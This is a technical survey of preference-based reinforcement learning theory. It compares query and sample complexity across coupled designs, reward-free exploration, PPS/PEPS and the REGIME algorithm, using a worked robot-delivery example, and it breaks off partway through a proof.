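# Separating Human Comparisons from Environment Samples in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

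## The setting: counting episodes and comparisons separately

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave from a person's judgments about which of two attempts at a task went better. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires a reward, a number that scores every step the agent takes. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula for the reward, and a slightly wrong formula can produce behaviour that scores well but is useless. Picking the better of two attempts is usually much easier. Engineers have taught robots and game-playing programs this way, and the same idea, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become a standard step in training large language models.

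Preference-based reinforcement learning needs both runs in the environment and answers from people. Runs can be plentiful, as when a simulated robot practises all night, but human answers are usually scarcer. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees for the general problem that hold after finitely many steps. It counts exploration steps and comparisons separately because comparisons often cost more. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) illustrates the scarcity with InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, far less than the internet-scale text used to train its base model, GPT-3.

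Sample complexity is the amount of interaction with the environment needed to reach a stated accuracy, and query complexity is the number of human answers needed to reach it. In early algorithms with proven guarantees, the two grew together, and much of the later theory is an attempt to separate them.

### A decision process with a hidden reward

The standard model of the environment is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a number of steps H, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of a policy for H steps, and a trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

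Suppose a robot has three steps to bring a cup from a kitchen to a desk. One door leads to a corridor and another to a lounge where people are talking, and the desk is one step beyond either. The lounge door always opens. The corridor door sticks one time in ten, and then the robot loses a step and does not reach the desk in time. The person waiting for the cup gives 1 point if it arrives and subtracts 0.4 if the robot goes through the lounge. A successful corridor trip is therefore worth 1, a lounge trip 0.6, and a trip delayed by the stuck door 0.

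The value of a policy is its expected total reward, which is 0.9 for the corridor and 0.6 for the lounge, so the corridor policy is optimal. At the start, the robot knows neither the one-in-ten chance nor the 0.4. It can learn the chance on its own by trying the door, but it needs the person to learn the 0.4.

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward,

r(τ) = φ(τ)·θ,

where φ(τ) is a known list of d features of the trajectory and θ is an unknown list of d weights. In the example φ(τ) records arrival and steps in the lounge, θ is (1, −0.4), and d is 2. The features usually add up step by step. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, also allow features of the path as a whole, at the price that the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier in the episode. Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, since one feature for every pair of state and action can represent any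 table of step rewards. But d is then the number of states times the number of actions, and a query count that depends "only on d" has become a large number.

### What one answer conveys

The person's answers are noisy, and the noise follows the gap in reward:

P(the person prefers τ₁ to τ₀) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)).

The increasing function σ is the link function. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the usual choice, it is the logistic sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A successful corridor trip beats a lounge trip with probability σ(0.4), about 60 percent, and beats a trip spent on the stuck door with probability σ(1), about 73 percent. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so a constant added to the reward of every trajectory cannot be inferred from the answers. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that this does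 no harm, because such a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The theory depends on noise in the judge's answers. Xu and colleagues compare a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing with one that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times more on average, yet a judge who never errs prefers the second in nine comparisons out of ten. If errors become rarer as the gap in reward widens, their frequency indicates the size of the gap. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that without a known link function, or without a lower bound on its slope, there are cases in which no number of answers determines the best policy. They also identify the model's weak spot as its assumption that preferences are transitive, since experiments have found people whose preferences are circular.

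The slope of the link function decides how much an answer is worth. For the logistic sigmoid,

σ′(x) = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))² = 1/(2 + e^x + e^(−x)),

where the second form comes from multiplying top and bottom by e^x. The inverse slope is therefore 2 + e^x + e^(−x). It equals 4 when the two trajectories are equally good and grows as they move apart, so its largest value, for which the literature writes κ (kappa), occurs at the largest possible reward difference R:

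κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

For differences up to 1, κ is about 5.1. For differences up to 10 it is about 22,000. (Some authors work with α = 1/κ instead. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, print a looser form, with twice the maximum trajectory reward in the exponent.)

If the true gap is either 0 or 1, the person prefers the better trajectory 50 or 73 percent of the time, and a few dozen answers are enough to distinguish the two cases. But if the gap is either 9 or 10, the person picks the worse trajectory only about once in 8,000 or once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few dozen answers will almost surely all favor the better trajectory in both cases.

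The effect of κ depends partly on the analysis and partly on which pairs the algorithm submits. The regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues contains a factor of κ, whereas Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtain √κ. These factors are squared in the number of comparisons, becoming κ² and κ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study language models that answer prompts, and they trace the exponential growth to lopsided pairings. Even a mediocre answer nearly always beats a weak fixed opponent, so the comparison provides little information about how to improve the answer. Their algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with the policy it has just learned, and its sample complexity grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. Exponential growth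 is therefore avoidable at least for prompts with single responses, although earlier authors had conjectured otherwise.

### The coupled loop

The algorithm in *Dueling RL* is the standard example of a coupled design, which collects a comparison in every round of interaction. When the environment's transitions are unknown, each round goes as follows.

1. From all answers so far, the algorithm computes the weights θ that make those answers most likely, together with a margin of error.
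2. It keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty about the weights and about the transitions.
3. Among these it picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have tested least, with a bonus for policies that visit poorly known states. A design matrix, which accumulates the feature differences compared so far, records what has been tested.
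4. It runs both policies, one episode each.
5. A person states which of the two trajectories is better.
6. The algorithm adds the answer to its data, updates the design matrix and the estimated transition probabilities, and starts again.

Wu and Sun stress that no one knows how to search efficiently for the pair of policies in step 3, even when there are few states and actions. This computational problem is separate from the amount of human work required.

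The first is waiting, because step 4 cannot begin until the previous answer has arrived, and step 5 cannot begin until the robot has finished. People wait for the machine, as Zhan and colleagues describe, and training pauses for people, as Wang and colleagues describe. Only one question is open at a time, so fifty annotators would be no faster than one. Practitioners reduce the number of interruptions by working in rounds. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model replaces the person and the learner is a simulated robot arm, the program collects a batch of comparisons, refits the reward, improves the policy and repeats. Labelling still has to alternate with training.

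The second quantity to count is the number of questions, and comparing two theorems by Pacchiano and colleagues isolates how unknown transitions affect it. When the transitions are known, their bound on the reward lost over T rounds grows like κ·d·√T and contains no term for the number of states or actions. When the transitions are unknown, the bound has additional terms that grow with both. The person's preferences are no more complicated in this case, but learning how the environment works takes more rounds, and each round includes a question.

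If the robot is in a building with a thousand sticky doors, it needs a great many episodes to learn which doors open reliably, but two weights still describe the person's preferences. Under the coupled loop, the person must compare every pair of trips, although the answers contain no information about the doors.

### Decoupled in time, decoupled in number

A design can decouple comparisons from episodes in two senses. It is decoupled in time if it runs all its episodes before collecting any comparisons. It is decoupled in number if the number of comparisons does not depend on how hard the transitions are to learn.

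The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues decouples comparisons from episodes in both number and timing. It explores without any reward, records a chosen set of trajectory pairs, sends the whole set to people at once, and computes a policy from their answers. The number of queries depends on the reward's features and on κ, but not on the size of the environment. Wang and colleagues decouple only the number, using an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a person. The interface supplies the algorithm with estimated rewards and asks the person when the reward functions still compatible with past answers disagree about a trajectory. Questions therefore come up throughout training, but their number does not grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

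The opposite combination is easy to construct. A method could record every pair of trajectories produced while exploring the thousand-door building, then send them all to annotators. This removes the waiting but requires as many comparisons as before. Counting episodes and comparisons separately also doesn't make the two counts independent. The method of Xu and colleagues solves a small comparison problem at every state, so the number of comparisons grows with the number of states, even when a simulator lets the method start from any state.

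Each kind of separation can increase the amount of data needed. Wang and colleagues object to learning the whole reward before training the policy, because gathering suitable trajectories is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself and so requires extra episodes. Zhan and colleagues report no extra episodes, but the claims are compatible because Zhan and colleagues compare their method with the coupled loop, while Wang and colleagues use the best algorithms for a single known reward as their baseline. Making the number of comparisons independent of the environment does not always reduce that number either. A second algorithm by Wang and colleagues requests comparisons in every iteration, and its query count depends on the difficulty of the transitions. However, that count depends linearly on the complexity of the reward functions, while the dependence is cubic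 for their interface applied to the same class of problems. The coupled version could therefore well need fewer comparisons when the reward is complicated and the environment is simple.

### A good final policy or low regret

The number of comparisons needed also depends on the learner's goal. One goal is to find an ε-optimal policy, which means that the algorithm must, with high probability, end by outputting a policy whose value is within ε of the best, regardless of how it performed while learning. With ε = 0.1, the robot must return a policy worth at least 0.8, which rules out the lounge. The other goal is low regret, the reward lost over all episodes by not playing the best policy. A round with one corridor policy and one lounge policy has an average value of 0.75 and adds 0.15 to the regret, regardless of what the robot learned from it.

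A regret guarantee can be converted into a guarantee for a single policy. If the total loss over T rounds is at most C√T, a policy drawn at random from those played has an expected loss of at most C/√T, which falls to ε after T = C²/ε² rounds. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) uses this conversion for ordinary rewards, and *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) extends it to comparisons. The policy is drawn at random because, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out, cumulative regret gives no guarantee about the last policy. In a coupled design, C²/ε² is also the number of comparisons, and C depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

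The goals call for different amounts of human work because only one has a stopping point. Once the reward is known accurately enough for the target ε, no more comparisons are needed, and with everything else fixed their number is of order 1/ε². Keeping regret low over longer and longer runs requires increasingly accurate knowledge of the reward. Wu and Sun quantify this tradeoff with an algorithm that asks for a comparison only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, regret is of order T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons is of order T^(2β), leaving out all other factors. Over 10,000 rounds, β = 1/4 gives a regret of order 1,000 with about 100 comparisons. With β = 1/2, regret falls to order 100, the best possible dependence on T, but the algorithm asks for a comparison in practically every round. The number of comparisons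 is again of order 1/ε² if ε is taken to be the average loss per round, T^(−β).

Regret is also a poor measure for designs that finish exploring before they ask for comparisons. Until the first comparison, the learner knows nothing about the preferences, so each episode can lose a constant amount. Suppose a design explores for T₀ of its T episodes, asks for at most T₀ comparisons, and then commits to a policy with an error of about 1/√T₀. Its regret is of order T₀ + T/√T₀, which is smallest, at order T^(2/3), when T₀ is about T^(2/3). No choice of comparisons reduces this to order √T. Such designs therefore guarantee an ε-optimal policy instead, and their analyses start by counting the episodes needed to explore an environment before any reward is known.

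## Exploring the environment before any reward is known

An agent without a reward can still learn where its actions lead. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as a problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and records states and actions without seeing a reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded data, without running more episodes. The same data must work for any number of reward functions, including ones an adversary picks after seeing the data. The sample complexity is the number of episodes K needed to achieve this.

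Jin and colleagues had engineers in mind rather than annotators. Engineers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks right, and an ordinary algorithm would have to explore again after each adjustment. The scheme works just as well for the robot with the cup, which can explore the doors first and receive the lounge penalty afterwards.

### Why covering the environment is enough

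Some states are so hard to reach that no practical number of episodes would reveal what happens there, but these states barely affect the value of any policy. If the robot can enter a certain room at best once in a million episodes, that room changes a policy's value by at most a millionth of the largest total reward, whatever the reward turns out to be. Jin and colleagues therefore define a state at step h as δ-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ, and they ignore the rest.

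1. For each state s and step h, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach s at that step.
2. It runs EULER, an existing algorithm for ordinary rewards, on the artificial reward and keeps all the policies that EULER plays. At s itself, it replaces their action with a uniformly random one.
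3. It pools the policies for all states and steps. For each of N further episodes, it draws a policy at random from the pool, runs it and records the trajectory.

EULER suits this job because its error shrinks along with the best achievable value, which is small when s is hard to reach. After enough episodes, its policies reach each significant state at least half as often, on average, as the best policy does. The random action costs a factor of A, and drawing from a pool that serves S states at H steps costs a factor of SH. So for every significant state s, every action a and every policy π,

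P_π(s, a at step h) ≤ 2SAH · μ(s, a at step h),

where μ is the distribution of the recorded data. No policy visits a significant state and action more than 2SAH times as often as the data do.

In the planning phase, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then passes the estimated model and the reward to any standard planner. The proof must show that every policy has almost the same value in the model as in the real environment. The difference between the two values is a sum over the H steps, where each term is the model's error in predicting the value of the next state, averaged over the states that the policy visits.

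Insignificant states add at most HSδ to the error per step, because there are at most S of them, the policy visits each with probability below δ, and no error exceeds H. The total over the episode is at most H²Sδ, which equals ε/2 when δ = ε/(2SH²). For the significant states, the average squared error on the data is of order H²S/N, simultaneously for all value functions. Averaging over the policy's visits instead of the data multiplies this by at most 2SAH. Taking the square root and summing over H steps gives an error of order √(H⁵S²A/N), which falls below ε/2 when N is of order H⁵S²A/ε².

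The model then misjudges every policy by at most ε. It can undervalue the truly best policy by ε and overvalue its own favourite by ε, so the favourite is at most 2ε worse than the best, plus whatever error the planner makes. Nothing in the argument refers to a particular reward. Building the pool of policies takes further episodes, and the full count is

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε,

without constants and logarithms. The second term is of lower order in 1/ε, but it contains S⁴, and it will matter below.

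### What the missing reward costs

Several groups have since improved the dependence on H. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved that reward-free exploration needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes when transition probabilities may change from step to step. This lower bound matches the leading term of the upper bound that earlier algorithms had reached. Learning with a single known reward takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, so exploring without knowing the reward takes about S times as many.

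*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes this factor to coverage, since the agent must prepare for each of the S states that a later reward might make important. This is roughly right, but the proofs trace the factor more exactly to learning the whole distribution over next states, which takes about S times as many tries as learning one average. The agent needs the whole distribution to be safe against every later reward. Suppose one action sends the robot into one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely, and the robot tries it 400 times. If somebody named 500 good rooms beforehand, the robot can estimate its chance of landing in one of them to within a few percentage points. But if the reward is chosen afterwards and marks exactly the rooms the robot entered, about 330 of them, the robot will estimate its chance of success at 100 percent when the true chance is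 about 33 percent.

The lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses this situation. In their basic construction, only one state has unknown transitions, which lead to 2n final states with nearly equal probabilities. To find a good policy for every reward on those final states, the agent must learn the distribution for each action, which takes on the order of nA/ε² episodes. They then put n such states at the ends of a binary tree. An adversary can reward a visit to any one of these n states, and a good policy must then go there, so the agent must have learned the distributions at all n states. With n proportional to S, this gives a bound of order S²A/ε², and a chain of rewards in the final states raises it to H²S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen gain another factor of H by letting the agent wait at the start while the transition probabilities change over time, which multiplies the number of distributions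 to learn.

Their algorithm supports the same explanation. It uses one exploration policy both to prepare for every reward and to prepare for a modest list of rewards fixed in advance. The agent therefore goes to the same places in both cases, but preparing for every reward takes more data from them, so the algorithm records more episodes by a factor of S.

A human annotator has only one reward. By the survey's reckoning, reward-free exploration becomes worthwhile once the agent will face about S different rewards, so it would be inefficient for a single annotator. However, the lower bound applies only to an agent that must be ready for any reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the number of candidate rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H, exploring without a reward needs no more data than learning with a known one, at least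 for small ε. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) cites an algorithm whose episode count grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A fine grid over d reward weights has exponentially many points in d, so the logarithm of that number is of order d. For a linear reward, this suggests that the extra factor in the episode count is about d instead of S, which would mean far fewer episodes for the robot in the thousand-door building.

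When the transition probabilities stay the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs about S²A/ε² episodes, with only a logarithmic dependence on the episode length H.

### Environments too large to list

A sample count that grows with S² is useless for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same state twice. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) replace the table of states with d known features φ(s,a) of each state-action pair. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of these features.

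Giving every state its own artificial reward is now impossible, so the agent's uncertainty serves as the reward. The algorithm keeps a design matrix Λ, the sum of the outer products φφᵀ over all visits so far plus the identity matrix. The quantity

u(s,a) = β·√(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)),

capped at H, is large where the features point in a direction that few visits have covered. In every episode the agent plans for the reward u/H, runs the resulting policy and updates Λ. As it visits uncertain places, they lose their reward.

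In the planning phase, the algorithm fits a value function to the data by least squares and adds u to it as a margin for error. The loss of the final policy is then at most the total u that the policy would collect. If that total were still large, the policy would have earned a high exploration reward, and the exploration phase would have found it. The method needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states and actions. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to d²H⁵/ε². No algorithm can improve on the d² factor, even for a single known reward, so the missing reward adds no factor of d in this setting. This is compatible with the extra S for small environments, because a table of states and actions is a linear process with d = SA, so d² = S²A², which already exceeds S²A.

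This result depends heavily on the assumption about transitions. Wang and colleagues also examine a weaker assumption, under which only the value function of the best policy is linear in the features. They construct deterministic environments, with d polynomial in H, in which every reward-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H episodes. Exponentially many paths look alike until the next-to-last step, and only one leads to a state where the choice of action matters. The reward identifies that path, but the agent receives it only after exploration has ended. If the agent knows the reward from the start, a polynomial number of episodes is enough in these environments. Exploring without a reward therefore requires features that describe the environment's transitions as well as the value of the best policy.

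### Letting comparisons choose the actions

The planning phase needs a reward function, but a person who compares trajectories does not supply one. Zhan and colleagues estimate the reward from the person's answers, after using reward-free learning to build a model of the environment. Xu and colleagues instead use the comparisons to choose actions directly, without estimating a reward.

The tool is a dueling bandit algorithm. Given K options, it repeatedly proposes two, is told only which one won, and finally returns an option that loses to any other with probability at most slightly above one half. One such algorithm, OPT-Maximize, needs on the order of K/ε² comparisons to keep that probability at or below 1/2 + ε.

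Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), the simpler of the two main methods, assumes a simulator that can start from any state. PPS works backwards from the last step.

1. At each state of the current step, PPS starts a dueling bandit whose options are the A actions.
2. When the bandit proposes two actions, the simulator starts twice from that state. It takes one action in the first run and the other in the second, and both runs then follow the policy already found for the later steps.
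3. A person compares the two partial trajectories, and the bandit receives the answer.
4. When the bandit finishes, PPS fixes the winning action at that state. After all states of the step, it moves one step back.

In the robot's case, PPS first settles what to do in the corridor and in the lounge. Only then does it compare the two doors in the kitchen, with sensible behaviour behind each. Working backwards also keeps the errors under control, because the total loss is a sum of one loss per step. If every choice is within about ε/H of the best, the final policy is within ε. A bandit with accuracy ε/H needs H²A/ε² comparisons, and there is one bandit per state, so PPS needs

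H²SA/ε² comparisons and H³SA/ε² simulator steps,

since each comparison requires two runs of up to H steps. Here S counts the states of all steps together, and no policy has a value above 1. The number of comparisons is H² times the lower bound that Xu and colleagues quote.

Without a simulator, the agent has to travel to a state before it can try actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) therefore runs EULER with the artificial reward already described to learn to reach each target state, again working backwards from the last step. Whenever an episode reaches the target, the agent takes one of the two actions being compared and follows the current policy to the end. After two arrivals, a person compares the two continuations. PEPS thus requests comparisons throughout exploration, and the next pair of actions depends on the answers.

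PEPS has two versions, which divide the work differently between the person and the agent. The first sets the accuracy of every bandit to about ε/H in advance, as PPS does, so it needs the same number of comparisons, H²SA/ε², however hard the states are to reach. But hard-to-reach states require many more steps from the agent. The agent can ignore states that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2S), but a state at that threshold takes 2S/ε episodes per visit. Collecting H²A/ε² comparisons there takes on the order of H²SA/ε³ episodes. With S target states and H steps per episode, the total is on the order of H³S²A/ε³ steps.

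The second version runs the same number of episodes for every target, of order HSA/ε², instead of fixing an accuracy in advance. A target that the agent seldom reaches gets few comparisons and perhaps a poor action, but this does little harm because the agent is seldom there. If μ is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the target, an error of about ε/√(μSH) there is tolerable, and these errors add up to no more than order ε. The steps fall to H²S²A/ε², while the comparisons rise to HS²A/ε² because easily reached states now get more comparisons than necessary.

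Both versions also need S⁴AH³/ε steps for EULER to learn to reach the targets. As printed, the second version keeps requesting comparisons during those additional episodes, and its proof bounds the comparisons only by the total number of episodes, so the stated comparison count doesn't quite follow. Stopping at each state after about HSA/ε² comparisons restores that count, since no state needs more.

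### Four times the questions

This example uses H = 5 steps, S = 20 states in total, A = 2 actions and ε = 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Comparisons | Steps, leading term | Steps, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³SA/ε² = 500,000 | none |
| PEPS, accuracy set in advance | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³S²A/ε³ = 100 million | S⁴AH³/ε = 400 million |
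| PEPS, no accuracy set | HS²A/ε² = 400,000 | H²S²A/ε² = 2 million | S⁴AH³/ε = 400 million |

With the extra term included, the first version of PEPS takes 500 million steps and the second takes 402 million. The second version therefore saves about a fifth of the steps but needs 300,000 more human answers, which is not worthwhile wherever answers are the scarce resource. By the leading terms alone, it asks four times as many questions as the first and saves 98 percent of the steps. The leading term exceeds the extra term only when ε is below 1/S (here 0.05) in the first version and below 1/(HS²) (here 0.0005) in the second.

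These are upper bounds from the proofs, and the methods may need far less. The extra term comes from training EULER separately for every target. Ridel and Cohen replace those runs with a single run in which the reward for a state and action is roughly one divided by the number of visits so far. This cuts the lower-order term of reward-free exploration from S⁴AH⁷/ε to H⁴S²A/ε episodes, or from 400 million steps to 200,000 in the units of the table.

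In the same units, the second version of PEPS has the same exploration bound as the method of Jin and colleagues, so the bounds show no saving from mixing questions into exploration. Xu and colleagues write that PEPS depends less on H because it never computes a pool of exploration policies, but the difference comes from how the two papers count. Jin and colleagues count the states at each step separately and allow a reward of 1 per step. For total rewards of at most 1, Zhang and colleagues restate their bound as S²AH³/ε² + S⁴AH⁶/ε episodes. Replacing S with S/H, for states spread evenly over the steps, and multiplying by H to turn episodes into steps gives H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε, which is exactly the PEPS guarantee.

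In their appendix, Xu and colleagues describe PEPS2, a variant that initially separates environment exploration from human comparisons. It trains a policy for reaching each state, runs that policy to estimate how often it succeeds, and only then starts the bandits, each with an accuracy suited to its state. PEPS2 works with any dueling bandit algorithm, including those that need a target accuracy in advance. Its stated guarantee matches that of the second version of PEPS up to logarithmic factors, but omits the runs that estimate the success rates. By the paper's theorem, these runs add about HS³/ε² steps, or 4 million in the example.

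Even PEPS2 cannot send its questions to annotators in one batch, because the trajectories for an early step depend on the actions chosen for later steps, and those choices depend on the annotators' answers. At best, the bandits for all states of one step could run in parallel. Each bandit uses only answers about its own state, so the number of questions grows with S.

### The assumptions and the experiments

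The guarantees rest on an assumption about policies. If policy π₁ has a higher value than π₂ from some state, a random trajectory of π₁ must beat a random trajectory of π₂ with probability at least

1/2 + C₀·(value of π₁ − value of π₂),

for some constant C₀ > 0. In the robot's case, the corridor policy is worth 0.3 more than the lounge policy. With the link function σ(x), it wins 0.9·σ(0.4) + 0.1·σ(−0.6), or about 57 percent of comparisons, as the assumption requires.

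OPT-Maximize also needs strong stochastic transitivity: if π₁ is better than π₂ and π₂ is better than π₃, then π₁ must beat π₃ at least as reliably as π₁ beats π₂ and as π₂ beats π₃. The second version of PEPS uses a different bandit algorithm, Beat-the-Mean, which also requires that π₁'s advantage over π₃ be no greater than the sum of π₁'s advantage over π₂ and π₂'s advantage over π₃.

Xu and colleagues note that their main assumption holds when the Bradley-Terry-Luce model describes comparisons between policies, with policy values in place of trajectory rewards. It does not follow from the same model for trajectories, and it can fail when transitions are random and the person judges decisively. Suppose the corridor door opens only 55 percent of the time and the person judges more sharply, with link function σ(10x). The corridor is now worth 0.55 and the lounge 0.6, yet the corridor wins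 0.55·σ(4) + 0.45·σ(−6), or 54 percent of comparisons. More comparisons would only make PEPS more likely to choose the corridor, which has the lower value. The assumption is safe when the preference probability is linear in the reward difference, or when transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory wins with a fixed probability above one half.

Zhan and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity a potentially strong assumption and point out that the method applies only to environments small enough to list. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) name the restrictions inherited from the bandit algorithms and the suboptimal sample complexity as main limitations.

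Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in two simulated environments. In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent travels from the upper left to the lower right corner, moving only right or down, and three randomly placed cells give a reward of 1/3 each. The other environment has 20 states, four at each of five steps, with random transitions and rewards. A program generated preferences from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, once with almost no noise and once with a lot. The researchers compared PEPS with Double Posterior Sampling (DPS), which draws plausible rewards and transitions from a Bayesian model, and EPMC, which estimates the value of actions from preferences. They gave every method between two and eight episodes per non-terminal state and repeated each experiment 32 times.

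PEPS did better than DPS and EPMC in both environments. In the grid, it almost always found the exact optimum when preferences were nearly noiseless, but the results of all three methods varied widely when preferences were noisy. In the random environment, its lead exceeded two standard deviations. EPMC hardly improved as the budget grew. In another test with very noisy linear preferences, PEPS did no better than the others in the grid but kept its lead in the random environment. The authors suspect that DPS and EPMC explore almost at random, since both need good value estimates before they can explore efficiently.

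The comparison was not quite even. The authors tuned several settings of PEPS but left the other two methods at or near their defaults, and both have a different purpose, which for DPS is low regret. The version of PEPS they tested also differs from the one they analysed, because it uses Q-learning, a simpler method, in place of EULER and compares actions at whatever state the agent reaches. The random environment has the same S and H as the worked example, and PEPS found good policies there within 160 episodes, or 800 steps. This is encouraging, but the experiments fixed the number of comparisons at one for every two episodes, so they did not test whether extra comparisons can replace exploration.

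## Choosing every comparison in advance when the reward is linear

Unlike PEPS2, an algorithm for linear rewards can choose every comparison before it receives any answers. Statisticians have long planned experiments this way. Suppose a person could report the reward difference between two trajectories directly, with some random error. Each report would measure x·θ, where x is the difference between the trajectories' lists of features. The answers would determine the estimate of θ, but its precision would depend only on the values of x, which the algorithm knows beforehand.

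A comparison gives less information than such a report, and the amount depends on θ because the link function flattens when the two rewards in a pair are far apart. Zhan and colleagues assume the flattest possible slope, 1/κ, for every pair, which lets their algorithm, REGIME, choose all its comparisons in advance.

### How REGIME works

REGIME assumes d known features and d unknown weights at each step, so a trajectory of H steps has Hd features and the weight vector θ has Hd entries. Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of the trajectories that policy π produces. The value of π is then φ(π)·θ.

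1. An exploration algorithm that needs no reward, such as the one by Jin and colleagues, learns a model of the transitions.
2. From this model, REGIME can compute an estimate φ̂(π) of the average features of any policy. It also sets up a design matrix Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix.
3. It searches for the two policies whose feature difference x = φ̂(π⁰) − φ̂(π¹) has the largest uncertainty √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). It adds xxᵀ to Σ and repeats the search until it has N pairs of policies.
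4. It runs both policies of each pair once in the environment and records the two trajectories.
5. It sends all N pairs of trajectories to people, who mark the better one in each.
6. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood. The estimate θ̂ maximizes the sum of log σ(θ·(φ(preferred) − φ(other))) over all pairs.
7. It returns the policy with the highest estimated value φ̂(π)·θ̂.

Step 3 takes place entirely inside the model, so REGIME has the full list of policy pairs before it runs any of them. Only step 5 needs people, and any number of annotators can work on it in parallel. Engineers can tune everything else without having annotators available. They can also replace step 7 with any other reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the learned reward.

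Adding a third policy for the robot with the cup, staying in the kitchen, shows how the search distributes comparisons across pairs of policies. Each policy has two features, its average number of arrivals and its average number of steps in the lounge. These are (0.9, 0) for the corridor policy, (1, 1) for the lounge policy and (0, 0) for staying. The table lists the squared uncertainty xᵀΣ⁻¹x of each pair before each choice. For simplicity, the calculation uses these two features for the whole trip, an exact model and λ = 1, which is smaller than the theory requires.

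| Round | Lounge or staying | Corridor or lounge | Corridor or staying | REGIME picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.81 | lounge or staying |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | lounge or staying |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 | corridor or lounge |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.42 | corridor or staying |

REGIME first picks lounge and staying because they differ in both features, but comparing them only tests the sum of the two weights. After choosing this pair twice, it picks corridor and lounge, which differ mainly in the lounge penalty, and then corridor and staying, which differ only in arrivals. None of the four choices depends on whether the person minds the lounge.

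### The guarantee and its proof

Let L be an upper bound on the length of the feature vector at each step, and B an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. Let ε′ be the error of the transition model. For every policy and every step, the predicted probabilities of the next state may be off by a total of at most ε′, on average over the states and actions that the policy visits. Zhan and colleagues prove that REGIME returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ if

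λ ≥ 4HL²,

N ≥ λκ²B²L²H⁴d² log(1/δ)/ε², up to constants and logarithms,

ε′ ≤ ε/(6BL√(H⁵d log N)).

With the smallest permitted λ, the number of comparisons N is of order κ²B²L⁴H⁵d²/ε². This order does not depend on the size of the policy class, because the same estimate of θ is accurate for all policies.

The proof is easiest to follow when the transition model is exact. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that REGIME returns. Since π̂ has the highest value under the estimated weights θ̂, its true value falls short of the best by at most

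(φ(π*) − φ(π̂))·(θ − θ̂).

Write x for the feature difference φ(π*) − φ(π̂), and Σ for the final design matrix. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this expression by the product

√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) · √((θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂)).

The left factor, the design term, depends on which pairs REGIME chose. The right factor, the estimation term, depends on how well the answers determine the weights.

REGIME plans without access to π* or π̂, but it could have picked this pair in any round, and it always picked one with at least as much uncertainty. The uncertainty of a fixed pair cannot increase as Σ grows, so the design term is at most the average uncertainty of the N chosen pairs.

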